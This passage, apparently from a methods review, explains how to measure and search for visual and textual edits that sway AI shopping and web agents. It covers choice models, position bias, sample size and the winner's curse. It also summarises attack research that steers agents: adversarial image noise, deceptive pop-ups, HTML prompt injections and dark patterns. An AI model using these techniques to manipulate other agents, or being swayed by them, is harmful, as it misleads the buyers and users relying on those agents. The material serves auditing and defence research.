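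Removing a detail can also cause a leak. Erasing power lines from a house photo, for example, hides a drawback that the buyer will discover later. Text edits can leak too. ABxLab's list of nudges includes "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which changes the offer, and a notice that the product cannot be returned, which is a good reason to avoid it.

A feature is informative if it should change a sensible buyer's estimate of what they will get, and irrelevant otherwise. In a house listing, a pool is informative and a purple sunset behind the house is irrelevant. Many features could be either, depending on the setting. Being first on a page is informative if the shop sorts by customer rating, but irrelevant if the order is random. A suit in a job candidate's photo might show that the candidate prepared carefully, or only that someone edited the photo.

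An agent that prefers the house with the invented pool may be reasoning well from false evidence. This finding would matter for fraud, since sellers can fake photos, but it would not show that irrelevant visual details sway the agent. An audit for irrelevant influences should therefore forbid added amenities, or at least analyse winning images that contain them separately. A stricter identity test could ask people whether the two photos lead them to expect the same things from the property, as well as whether they show the same house.

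Text can satisfy the constraint most exactly, because two differently worded sentences can state the same fact. In the earlier example of buyers who keep or return a product, the favourable wording offset a 22.3% higher price in GPT-4o's choices. Buecheler and colleagues found that the same model showed no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. It is hard to think of an equivalent for photos, because nearly every change to a photo adds or removes information.

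### From choice probability to utility

The usual measure of success is the choice probability, the share of trials in which the agent picks the edited item. A simple model from economics and psychology connects it to preference. Suppose that on each trial the agent acts as if item a were worth Uₐ plus some random noise, and item b were worth U_b plus other random noise. It picks a when

Uₐ + noiseₐ > U_b + noise_b

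which is the same as

noise_b − noiseₐ < Uₐ − U_b

So the probability of choosing a is the probability that the difference in noise falls below the gap in utility. If that difference follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Uₐ − U_b)))

Turned round, it gives the gap from the win rate:

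Uₐ − U_b = ln(P / (1 − P))

If the edited photo wins 75% of the time, its odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 60% win rate gives a gap of 0.41, and a 50% win rate gives a gap of zero. Only the difference between the utilities matters, because adding the same amount to both leaves the win rate unchanged.

The model makes testable predictions. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time, the two utility gaps add up to 2 × ln 3 = ln 9, so a should beat c 90% of the time. If it doesn't, a single utility scale does not describe the agent's choices.

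A win rate also means little unless readers know what the comparison was against. *Visual Persuasion* compared three search methods. With Gemini 3 Flash as the chooser, the final images from one method won 67.5% of comparisons against their own earlier versions, but only 14.0% against the final images from the other two methods.

For a grid, the same model calculates an item's choice probability by dividing its exp(U) by the sum of exp(U) over all the items. Twelve equally attractive products each have a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. Raising one product's utility by ln 3 increases its probability to 3/(3 + 11), or 21.4%. An edit that adds 25 percentage points in a pair therefore adds 13 in this grid, even if the agent notices every item.

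The measure can't distinguish between sentences that both win nearly 100% of trials. A strong sales claim and the sentence about the serial number both won almost every trial with GPT-4o at equal prices, but the claim kept winning until its product cost 12.9% more. Buecheler and colleagues explain this price premium with a simple version of the utility model. If a sentence adds δ to the utility gap, and each percentage point of extra price subtracts λ, the agent is evenly split when the premium equals δ/λ. A large premium can therefore mean that the sentence is persuasive or that price has little effect on the model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the favoured products at more than double the price, but price also had little effect on its choices when there was no persuasive sentence.

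The premiums and the win rates rank the sentences in different orders, which wouldn't happen if λ were the same for every sentence. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials and the one that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" in 72%, but the premiums were 1.6% and 22.3% respectively. The estimated λ fell from about 1.1 with no persuasive sentence to about 0.1 with the wording about keeping the product, so that wording seems to make the model less responsive to price. "Utility" is therefore a summary of choices in one set-up, not a fixed number stored in the model.

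### Order effects and control pages

Position affects choices between two options as well as choices from a full shelf. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. Each pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 runs with position records, the model picked the same position in both orders for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. In one run, GPT-3.5 chose the second text about nine times in ten, so the bias is not always towards the first option.

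The standard precaution is to show each pair in both orders equally often, which stops position from favouring one item but also pulls the win rate towards 50%. If an agent chooses by position alone in 40% of pairs and picks the edited item in 75% of the rest, the edited item's overall win rate is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%. An agent that always picks the first option gives every item a win rate of exactly 50%, so it looks indifferent. In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in about 97% of trials. They also put each persuasive sentence on both products equally often, so that a preference for one product could not be mistaken for an effect of the sentence.

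Another approach, used in *Visual Persuasion* by Cherep and colleagues, is to discard pairs on which the agent changes its answer when the order changes. This prevents the search from accepting an edit because of where the edited item appeared, but it exaggerates the size of preferences. For example, an agent with no position bias that picks the edited item with probability 0.75 on each independent trial will pick it in both orders 56.25% of the time and the other item in both orders 6.25%. The edited item's share of the consistent answers is therefore 56.25/62.5, or 90%, which doubles the apparent utility gap from ln 3 to ln 9.

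A better method keeps all the answers and estimates the position effect. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, points to work from the 1970s that extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way. With a position effect β, the formula becomes

P(a beats b when a comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Uₐ − U_b + β)))

and β changes sign when a comes second. Averaging ln(P/(1 − P)) over the two orders cancels β and leaves the utility gap. Żatuchin also recommends recording the position in each trial and modelling its effect over removing the affected items.

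In a grid, an experimenter should move the edited item through many positions rather than make a single swap. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models with up to 160 options and found that most models mainly chose options near the front of the list. The pattern remained when the experimenters reversed the numbering, so it came from the order of the options more than from their labels.

The baseline is measured on unedited control pages. It should be 50% in a fair pair, but it can't be known in advance for a grid. The agents tested by Yu and colleagues clicked the unedited target in 26% to 36% of trials on average, far more than an even split would give on a long listing page. In *DECEPTICON*, agents triggered none of the unwanted outcomes on the control pages and finished at least 98.7% of the tasks. Cuvin and colleagues had no controls for their 100 tasks on copies of real sites, because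 they could not remove the dark patterns from them.

### Sample size and the luck of the winner

Suppose an edit wins 60% of comparisons, and an experimenter wants to tell this from 50%. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real effect 80% of the time. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of trials is

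n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

or 97 in each order. Grids need more, because the experimenter has to estimate the baseline too. Telling a 40% click rate from a 30% one takes about 356 trials on each of the two pages. Yu and colleagues ran 50 trials per variant for each agent and site. That is plenty for a jump from 28% to 77%, but the standard error of a difference between two rates near 30% is about 9 percentage points.

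These figures are valid only if trials are independent. Showing an agent the same two air fryers 194 times may be enough to establish which one it prefers, but it provides little evidence about how the agent would choose between other air fryers. For one sales claim, Buecheler and colleagues found that the price premium ranged from 10% to more than 26% across six pairs of headphones. Żatuchin found that win rates for product descriptions varied 3.7 times as much as chance differences between trials could explain, and win rates for film summaries varied 7.4 times as much. Running more trials on the same items does not reduce this kind of variation.

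Trying many edits also makes false discoveries more likely. If 48 variants have no effect and each is tested for an increase in clicks at the 5% level, an experimenter should expect about 2.4 false discoveries for each combination of agent and page. A search then makes this worse by selecting the variant with the highest score.

If a search tries 20 edits that have no effect, 50 times each, the standard error of each win rate is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best edit's observed win rate will therefore average 50 + 1.87 × 7.1, or about 63%, although its true rate is 50%.

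Useful edits suffer from the same inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the general case. If the true effects of the edits have standard deviation s and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, then only a fraction

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

of the winner's measured lead over the average edit is real. Suppose the 20 edits differ in their true win rates by a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. With 50 trials each, h² is 25/(25 + 50), or one third. The winner would then score about 66% on average, but its true win rate would be about 55%.

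Hu and Tang measured how much scores were inflated when a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept the versions that scored better on a fixed set of test items. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on items the loop had never used when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. These loops rewrote instructions rather than web pages, but a search that repeatedly tests new page versions on the same few products selects winners in the same way.

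The remedy is to freeze the winner and retest it on trials that were not used to choose it. In the loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Buecheler and colleagues did the same in a small search of their own. For each of five pairs of headphones, they picked the sentence with the highest price premium out of nine and measured its premium again in new trials. It was still 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine, so the advantage was not just luck in the first round. However, the new trials used the same headphones, and only a test on other products could show whether the winning sentences work more widely.

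## Running the search

Once researchers have settled what the agent chooses between, what may change and how to score the result, the search itself is a short loop:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes an instruction for changing the photo or page.
2. An image editor or web browser turns the instruction into a new version.
3. The judge model chooses between the new version and the best one so far, once in each order.
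4. If the new version wins in both orders, it becomes the best one so far. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. The loop repeats until new versions stop winning.

For photos, Cherep and colleagues write the loop in roughly this form:

p_new = Propose(p_best, history)

x_new = Edit(x₀, p_new)

keep x_new if the judge prefers it to x_best

Here x₀ is the original photo, p is an editing instruction, and the history contains earlier instructions and the judge's comments. Because the search varies instructions rather than pixels, it doesn't need access to the judge's internals, and each step produces a sentence that people can read.

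Requiring a win in both orders guards against position bias, but useless edits can still get through by chance. Suppose the judge is indifferent between two photos and answers at random. The new version then wins in both orders 25% of the time, and the two answers conflict 50% of the time. If the program makes up to three attempts to get a consistent answer, the new version's chance of acceptance rises to 25% + 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 44%. An edit that wins 75% of single comparisons gets through about 85% of the time. After a search of 20 or 30 rounds, the final photo will therefore contain changes that did nothing along with changes that worked.

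Cherep and colleagues describe the end of a search as an equilibrium, in which new versions win only about half of their comparisons. This means that none of the proposer's edits changes the judge's choices much. A search can level off this way even if stronger edits exist, because the proposer fails to generate them.

### Three searches over photos

*Visual Persuasion* compares three versions of the loop on four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. Each task had 100 photos. The products came from 20 categories, the houses were close in price, and the job candidates were synthetic people. Nano Banana, an image editor from Google's Gemini family, made the edits, and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in all three searches. Every search started from a plain instruction such as "Make this product more appealing to shoppers", with an order to leave the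 product itself unchanged, and could run for 10 to 30 rounds.

**VisualTextGrad** adapts TextGrad, an earlier method that uses a language model's written criticism to improve instructions. The criticism has a role similar to that of a gradient in ordinary training, which shows how to change each number in a network to reduce its error. In each round, the image editor applies the current instruction to the latest photo, with the original as a reference. A critic model then comments on how the instruction could make the item more appealing, and the program uses the recent comments to rewrite the instruction. In the published algorithm, the critic assesses the text of the instruction and never compares two photos, so the program never rejects a version for losing a comparison. It has no rule for stopping early, so it always runs for 30 rounds.

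**VisualFeedbackDescent** is closer to the common loop. The proposer writes a new instruction after reading the best one so far and the judge's comments on recent failures. The editor applies it to the current best photo, and the judge compares the two photos in both orders, with up to three attempts to get a consistent answer. The judge also explains what would have made it choose the losing photo. If the new photo wins, it becomes the best so far and the program clears the comments. The search stops after a set number of failures in a row.

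The method comes from *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), which argues that a choice between two versions alone carries at most one bit of information, while a written reason can also indicate what to change. In one test, a language model wrote code for drawings, and GPT-5-mini compared the results. After five rounds of comments, the drawings won more than half of their comparisons with drawings made in a single attempt in 19 of 20 combinations of subject and style, and exactly half in the other. The model had the judge's full criteria for the single attempt, so knowing the criteria was not enough to match the search. However, some of the search's advantage may have come from making more attempts.

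**CVPO**, short for competitive visual prompt optimization, keeps two rival photos throughout:

1. The editor makes two versions from the starting instruction.
2. Three judges compare them in both orders and explain their choices. A judge's vote counts only if it is the same both times.
3. If the vote is close to even after a minimum number of rounds, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the proposer writes three instructions for a replacement for the loser, using the judges' comments.
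5. The editor applies each instruction to the winning photo. A contest selects the strongest of the three results, which becomes the new rival.

The three judges are the same model with different prompts, so they have mostly the same preferences. Using several prompts reduces the odd effects of any single one, but it doesn't prevent errors the model makes however the prompt is worded. The stopping rule is coarse because there are at most three votes, so the winner's share can only be half, two thirds or all of them. One inconsistent judge can also produce a tie.

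### How much the search added

The table averages Cherep and colleagues' results for nine models that chose between the photos. The first three columns of percentages show how often photos from each stage won. Each comparison paired photos of different items from different stages, such as one hotel's edited photo and another hotel's original. Photos with no advantage would win 50% of the time.

| Method | Original | After one edit | After the search | Final photo against the other methods | Average rounds |
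|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30% | 57% | 67% | 19% | 30 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 28% | 53% | 73% | 60% | 24.9 |
| CVPO | 28% | 55% | 70% | 70% | 17.4 |

A single edit from the starting instruction, without feedback from the judge, raised the choice probability by about 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the task and method. VisualFeedbackDescent and CVPO often added another 0.1 to 0.3, while VisualTextGrad sometimes added almost nothing. In the averages above, the single edit accounts for more than half of the total rise for every method.

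These results come from new comparisons made after the search, so they don't include the lucky scores that helped a version win. But they leave out pairs where the model changed its answer when the order of the pair was reversed, which makes preferences look stronger than they are.

The head-to-head results suggest that choosing between photos matters. VisualTextGrad made the most rounds of edits but never used a comparison to reject an edit, and its final photos lost to those of the other methods about four times in five. The methods also differ in their prompts and in how they use earlier comments, so the results don't isolate the effect of choosing.

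CVPO needed the fewest rounds, but it makes three candidates in each, so a search produces about 50 photos, compared with about 25 for VisualFeedbackDescent. When Cherep and colleagues limited CVPO to one candidate per round, it made fewer photos than VisualFeedbackDescent and still beat it, though by a smaller margin, so the extra candidates explain only part of CVPO's lead. All the methods take a lot of compute, and the experiments as a whole used more than 1.8 million requests to models and produced over 125,000 images.

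### Searching over text, embeddings and strategies

Other searches change different parts of the page and use different feedback. Most began as attacks, but we can learn more about a model from their records than from their success rates.

*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) changed the text and image of one listing on a page of eight. All eight films or products fitted the user's request, and an agent choosing at random would pick the edited one 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 rewrote the description in small steps that kept its meaning similar, using the agent's choice after each rewrite as feedback. A second process added faint noise to the picture and tuned it on CLIP models. These models represent images and captions as points, called embeddings, in one shared space, where a photo of a dog lies near the words "a photo of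 a dog". The noise moved the picture's embedding towards that of a phrase that GPT-4.1 chose.

When the agent also ran on GPT-4.1, the new text alone led it to choose the edited film in 59% of trials and the edited product in 67%. With the noise added, the rates were 59% and 71%. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Across four agents and both settings, adding the noise never lowered the rate and raised it by at most eight points.

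A cruder method that put simple superlatives in the description did about as well on the GPT-4.1 agent, at 55% for films and 70% for products. But its edits were much easier to detect. When Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight items was manipulated, it identified the item with superlatives 98% of the time and the item with text found by the search 18.5% of the time.

Anyone can compare the old and new descriptions and suggest a rule, such as "the agent favours vivid language". Inspecting the noise doesn't suggest such a rule. The search used CLIP models to steer the noise towards a target phrase, but the agent may respond to it for some other reason.

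In *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025), a program moves an image's CLIP embedding towards that of a phrase such as "luxury" or "premium quality", with penalties for changing the image's appearance or distinctive features too much. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then turns the result back into a picture. The agent's choices don't influence these adjustments. The agent is tested only afterwards, when it chooses between the picture and three others in 100 trials with shuffled positions.

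TRAP succeeded in every case on three open models, but success meant only that the agent picked the image more than a quarter of the time. An image as attractive as its rivals would pass that test about 45% of the time by luck. The success rate stayed high when Kang and colleagues required the agent to pick the image more often, so luck does not explain the result. However, each case started from a deliberately poor image, so part of the improvement may have come from repairing it. The method also keeps no record of what changed, though the pictures may look natural. A winning picture might have richer colours, a cleaner background or a different texture, and we can't tell from the word "luxury" which of these mattered.

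Two further methods build up strategies in words. In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied pop-ups shown to agents that operate graphical interfaces. They first varied the pop-up's position, size and colour but kept its message fixed. The share of trials in which the agent clicked the wrong button varied by only 6.1 percentage points for one model and 11.7 for another. When they changed the message instead, the share rose from 16.2% to 68.4% and from 23.6% to 61.4%. They concluded that appearance matters little once a pop-up is visible. This may not apply to items in a grid, where a green card nearly tripled an agent's clicks in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

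EVA keeps the appearance fixed and rewrites one message at a time. If the agent closes the pop-up, the next message sounds more official. If the agent ignores it, the next message presents the pop-up as something to deal with before the task can continue. A reasoning model then turns the record of successful changes into rules, each with a type of website, a tactic and a message template.

*Genesis* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) instead keeps a growing library of strategies. For each new task, the program retrieves ten strategies that it used on similar tasks. It randomly alters those that scored below 5 out of 10 and combines those that scored above 5. A language model uses the results to write a new attack, a scorer rates the agent's response, and another model summarises what worked as a sentence or a piece of code. The attacks are prompt injections hidden in the page's HTML, so they reveal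 little about visible design, but the search method could also work on visible edits.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With GPT-4o, the full system succeeded within ten tries on 53.0% of tasks. Without the strategy library and the model that writes its summaries, the rate was 29.9%, and without the scorer it was 35.1%. But when they removed the scorer and stored the agent's full responses instead, the rate was 50.8%, so most of the useful information was in the responses.

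Rules written in words are easier to test than an image, because an experimenter can apply them to a new page and measure the effect. But they are still a language model's guesses about why something worked. In EVA and Genesis, the model derives the rules from records of successful attempts, and it can pick out a detail that made no difference.

### Bias from the proposing model

The main weakness of these searches is that the judge can only choose among the ideas proposed. This is a practical concern because a single edit in *Visual Persuasion* produced most of the average rise. The image editor was asked only to make the photo more appealing, so it relied on its own ideas of what sells. Cherep and colleagues suggest that image editors may already be able to work out which changes will have this effect.

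Their prompts narrow the ideas further. In the CVPO search for hotels, the proposer's prompt casts it as an expert interior designer and marketer, and lists ambience, decor, amenities, participants and staging as things it can change. The judge's prompt tells it to focus its comments on the same five things. The presence of people and luxury furniture in the winning photos therefore partly reflects this list.

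The bias does not make every finding false. If the judge repeatedly chooses a photo with warm light over the same photo without it, the light affects its choice, whoever suggested it. The bias mainly affects claims about which features matter most, because a feature's frequency among the winners depends on two rates:

frequency among winners ∝ how often the proposer suggests it × how often the judge accepts it

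Suppose 400 of 1,000 proposals add warm light and 20 add a blue wall. If the judge accepts half of the first group and 80% of the second, the search keeps 200 edits with warm light and 16 with a blue wall. Counting only these edits makes warm light look more than twelve times as important, although the judge was more likely to accept a blue wall. Cherep and colleagues draw their themes from differences between the original and final photos, so the themes reflect only edits that survived. Recording rejected proposals too would let an auditor calculate an acceptance rate for each feature. The auditor would need to compare rates from similar stages of the search, because an edit is more likely to beat an unimproved photo than one that has already won several rounds.

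Agreement between search methods is weaker evidence when the methods share components. All three methods in *Visual Persuasion* arrived at similar themes, such as evening light on houses and formal clothes on job candidates. Cherep and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits reflect stable properties of the models making the choices, and perhaps of people. But VisualTextGrad reached those themes without comparing any photos. All three methods use the same starting instruction and image editor, which could have produced much of the overlap. The editor and the judge are also both Gemini Flash models, so they may have learned similar standards for an attractive photo.

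The same problem is clearer in EVA. Lu and colleagues limited its changes to two themes, trust and urgency, because 96.6% of successful messages had drifted towards them anyway. This made the search fast, averaging fewer than two rounds per success. They acknowledge that the limit may also exclude more complex messages that a freer search would find.

The restriction also affects how to read their results about individual models. They report that most models are mainly susceptible to appeals to trust, and one to urgency. But the program tries trust after an agent closes a pop-up and urgency after an agent ignores one. Since the first rewrite usually worked, a model's reported susceptibility may largely reflect whether it closed or ignored the original pop-up. To compare the two tactics, an experimenter would have to try both on every agent, regardless of its first response.

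### Does the feedback steer the search?

Even with detailed comments at every step, the proposer could still produce its usual ideas. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using the family of methods that includes VisualTextGrad. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve written instructions for answering science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. In some runs, they deliberately gave the system wrong answers to learn from. If its written criticism worked like a gradient, this should have made the instructions worse and lowered accuracy.

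Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets. Leaving the correct answers out altogether lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles. Asking the model to improve an instruction, with no examples or feedback, raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic. Real feedback still gave higher accuracy than this on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic.

Melcer and colleagues think the process mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely learns much from a particular question. A proposer working on hotel photos might likewise respond to a detailed comment about a lobby by adding plants and warm light, which it would have added anyway. Their main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and a lower chance of detecting a small one, so they may have missed some harm from wrong feedback. They also studied instructions for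 solving problems, where one piece of general advice can help on almost every question.

Their design suggests three controls for a search over photos or pages:

- **No comments.** The proposer writes the same number of edits without the judge's explanations, while the judge still picks the winners. Any difference from the full search shows what the explanations added.
- **False comments.** The proposer receives comments about a different photo. If the winning features stay the same, the explanations did not steer the search.
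- **Random acceptance.** The program accepts or rejects each edit by coin toss. The features that build up come from the proposer and the image editor, because the judge has no influence.

Random acceptance, where a coin flip replaces the judge's choice, would be the most informative baseline for a list of winning features. If warm light appears in 70% of final photos when the judge chooses and 65% when the coin does, its frequency is poor evidence that the judge prefers it. If blue walls appear in 10% of photos with the judge and 1% with the coin, they deserve a closer look despite being uncommon. The same control would help with *Visual Persuasion*, which compares a search of up to 30 rounds with a single edit, because some of the search's additional gain may come from making more edits rather than from the judge's choices.

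### Widening the range of proposals

These controls can expose the proposer's influence, but they cannot reveal a feature the proposer never suggests. Researchers could reduce this problem by using several proposers that are unlikely to share the same ideas, such as models from different companies, human photographers, or models with other goals, like making a photo plainer or more accurate. Changing the goal may matter more than changing the company, since most large models were trained on similar marketing advice. A proposer could also look for edits that make the agent avoid an item. A slight blur had this effect in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and a proposer trying to improve a photo has no reason to suggest blurring it.

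Random proposals go further, because they do not depend on anyone's theory of what sells. They are easy to make for a page's code, because a program can draw colours, sizes and positions at random from the whole permitted range. Photos are harder, because an image editor needs an instruction in words. A program could write that instruction by combining objects, colours and kinds of light from a long general list, but the editor's own tendencies would still affect the result.

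The drawback of random edits is the number of trials they need. Most will do little, and detecting a 60% win rate takes about 194 trials, so testing 200 random edits properly would take nearly 39,000. It would take fewer to screen all of them with a few trials each, retest the most promising in new trials, and compare their success rate with that of the proposer's edits.

The search could also reward variety. CVPO prompts for proposals that are "VERY diverse" and do not overlap, but each round keeps only the candidate that does best against the current winner, so an unusual idea that comes second is lost. A stronger approach would keep the best edit of each kind, such as lighting, background, framing and people, even if one kind wins more often than the rest. This would produce a list of effects of different sizes instead of a single photo that combines the most successful edits.

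People who want only a high success rate have little reason to seek unusual proposals. In *Genesis*, removing the random alterations lowered the success rate with GPT-4o from 53.0% to 49.0%, while removing the step that combines successful strategies lowered it to 41.3%. An auditor who wants to know what a model relies on has more use for unusual proposals, including those that fail.

### Why *DECEPTICON* stopped after one round

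The loop that generated tasks for *DECEPTICON* could have made the dark patterns steadily more effective by using an agent's attempts as feedback. Cuvin and colleagues ran only one round, so the agent's attempts never influenced a design.

*DECEPTICON* limited the number of search rounds to avoid fitting the patterns to the agent used in the loop. The benchmark is for comparing many agents, and more rounds would have selected traps that exploited that one agent's weaknesses. That agent, and others built on similar models, would then have looked worse than the rest. The traps might also have become less like those on real websites, making the results a poorer guide to how agents cope with ordinary dark patterns.

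A search for what one model relies on deliberately fits its edits to that model, because the edits that work are evidence of what it relies on. A benchmark built without such a search still depends on where its patterns come from. Gemini 2.5 Pro built the dark patterns for 600 of the 700 tasks in *DECEPTICON* from a catalogue of tricks designed for people, and the patterns in the other 100 come from real websites, so the benchmark is unlikely to contain a trick that works only on machines.

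## Turning winning designs into named features and testing each one

A finished search leaves a set of before-and-after pairs. The three methods in *Visual Persuasion* produced 1,200 pairs, 100 for each method on each task. Someone looking through them would notice the sunsets and the suits but could easily miss other changes. To use the pairs as evidence about the judge model, researchers have to describe what the winning designs have in common, then test whether the model responds to those features.

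### From photo pairs to themes

Cherep and colleagues automated the description. A vision-language model compares each original photo with its winning version and writes down the visible differences. Because it works from the photos themselves, it can also report changes that no editing instruction asked for. A program then condenses the 100 descriptions for each method and task:

1. The program computes an embedding of each description, which places similar descriptions close together.
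2. A clustering algorithm merges the closest items step by step until it has built a tree that joins all 100.
3. The program cuts the tree at several levels, halving the number of clusters each time. With 100 descriptions, this gives 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1.
4. At the lowest level, a language model summarises the descriptions in each cluster. At every higher level, it summarises the summaries from the level below.

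The top summary covers all 100 pairs and lists four to six themes. These are the themes from CVPO, the method whose photos won most often.

| Task | Themes in the winning photos |
|---|---|
| Hotels | Indoor trees and green walls; velvet, marble and gold; amber light; murals and wood panelling; deep greens, blues and ochres; guests and staff in formal clothes |
| Houses | Sunset or dusk with the lights on; stone paths, pools and fire pits; lawns, hedges and flower beds; new garage doors, siding and outdoor seating; no power lines, signs or vehicles |
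| People | Suits, ties and glasses; offices or skylines in the background; closer cropping; smiles and direct eye contact; desks, tablets and portfolios |
| Products | Furnished rooms, gardens or streets in place of plain backgrounds; plants, textiles and cookware as props; golden light, sparkles and starry skies; people using the product; open products that show their contents |

The list gives no counts, so a theme might come from 80 of the 100 photos or from eight. An auditor can find out by tracing the theme back down the tree to the original descriptions. The pipeline also doesn't use the judge's choices, only the differences between winners and originals. Since a search keeps some useless edits along with the useful ones, a theme on the list may have had no effect on those choices.

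The three methods mostly produced similar themes but differed in some details. VisualTextGrad replaced bright hotel colours with beige and grey, while CVPO moved towards emerald and navy. VisualTextGrad also added vehicles to some photos of houses, while the other two methods removed them. Unlike the other two, VisualTextGrad never rejected a photo for losing a comparison, so these differences may show where the judge's choices steered the other searches. They would be good candidates for a direct test.

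### Applying only the themes

If the themes capture what made the photos win, applying them directly should work about as well as the search. To check this, Cherep and colleagues wrote CVPO's themes into an instruction for each task and had the image editor apply it to the original photos in a single edit. They compared the results with the final photos from the search and with photos edited under the plain instruction to make the item more appealing.

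For hotels and houses, the themed edits came closer than the plain edits to the choice probability of the search results. For people, the themed edits did slightly better than the search results. The themes had come from these photos, so Cherep and colleagues repeated the test on 20 new photos per task. The themed edits again beat the plain edits in three of the four tasks.

Products were the exception, as their themed versions won less often than the plain edits in the test on the original photos. The 100 products came from 20 categories, and the top-level summary had merged ideas that suit only some of those categories. Opening a product to show cash and credit cards suits a wallet, and a cooking scene suits a frying pan, but neither helps sell a bed.

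Cherep and colleagues then summarised each category separately and applied its themes only to new products of the same kind. This time the originals won 35.9% of their comparisons, the plain edits 55.9% and the themed photos 59.2%. The researchers take this as strong support for their explanation. The themed photos no longer lost to the plain edits, but a lead of 3.3 points with a p-value of about 0.1 is not a clear gain. Each category's themes also came from only about five photos. Editing the same new products twice, once with their own category's themes and once with another category's, would be a more convincing test.

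The comparison with plain edits has another weakness in all four tasks, because the themed instruction differed from the plain one in more than its themes. It also described the editor as an expert, listed the kinds of things the editor could change, presented the guidelines as proven, and asked for substantive changes instead of small ones. Any of these differences could have led to bolder edits, which might win whatever they contain. An experimenter could check this by keeping the rest of the instruction and replacing the themes with others, such as features that the proposer had suggested and the judge had rejected.

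The test also applies five or six themes at once, so even when it shows that the list works, some of the themes may contribute nothing.

### Evening out the photos

The opposite test removes differences and measures whether the preference disappears too. Cherep and colleagues tried a version of this, mainly as a defence, called image normalisation. Before a model chooses between two photos, an image editor evens out the visual properties that should not matter for the task, once or three times in a row.

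Three passes narrowed the gap between original and winning photos more than one pass did, but the models still favoured the winners. Their answers also became less consistent when the photos swapped places, as expected if their preference was weaker. Human choices shifted too. The published regression estimates imply that, after three passes, the winning version's share fell from 72% to 57% for hotels and from 66% to 50% (no preference) for products.

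This does not prove that the named themes caused the original preference. The image editor worked on whatever differences it found, including any that were not on the list. It also changed both photos, making the winners more like their originals and giving the originals some of the winners' properties. If a plain house gains a sunset, the preference for its rival can disappear even though the model still responds to sunsets. Removing only one named theme from a winning photo would test that theme more directly.

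### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can also skip the search and start with a list of named features. Yu and colleagues tested 48 style-sheet changes in eight families, such as background colour, card size and font. They used five sites, four agents and 50 trials per combination, for up to 48,000 trials. Because the researchers choose each change themselves, they don't have to interpret a winning design afterwards.

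Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Cards at 1.2 and 1.5 times normal size raised clicks by 12% and 20% compared with a card at 0.8 times normal size. Position had a larger effect. When the item moved from first place to last, the click rate fell from 36.4% to 0.8% for OpenAI's computer-use agent and from 28% to 3% for the agent running on GLM-4.1V.

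Yu and colleagues found that blur generally had a larger effect when it covered the whole card than when it covered only the photo. A one-pixel blur over the card cut the OpenAI agent's clicks from 36.4% to 6.4%, while the same blur on the photo alone cut them to 23.3%. For Qwen3-VL, however, blurring only the photo was enough to cut clicks from 32% to 6%. They conclude that the agents depend heavily on the card's text. Whole-card blur alone could not show this, because it blurs the photo too. Comparing it with photo-only blur supports the conclusion for the OpenAI agent but not for Qwen3-VL.

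They describe the effect of fonts as minor, which is true on average, but some fonts had large effects. Type of 22 or 24 pixels was among the ten most successful variants for each of the four agents. The serif font Merriweather raised GLM-4.1V's clicks from 28% to 64%. Colours also affected agents differently. One shade of purple raised the OpenAI agent's clicks from 36.4% to 44.5% but cut GLM-4.1V's from 28% to 6%. Averaging over a family of variants, or over agents, can hide such effects, as averaging over product categories did in *Visual Persuasion*.

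Some of the headline effects are also less certain than they look. Yu and colleagues calculated a p-value for each of 52 settings. The p-value for the largest card was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction for 52 tests would lower the threshold to 0.05/52, or about 0.001. Only three settings pass it: an orange background, last place on the page, and a slight blur over the whole card.

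A paired design can also help show why a change works if it records which wrong action the agent takes. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of web tasks that differ only in a chart. One chart in each pair is clear and the other is misleading, for instance because it plots two series on different scales. A careful reader could still reach the right answer from the misleading chart. Every task offers a correct action, an action that follows from misreading the chart, and an irrelevant one.

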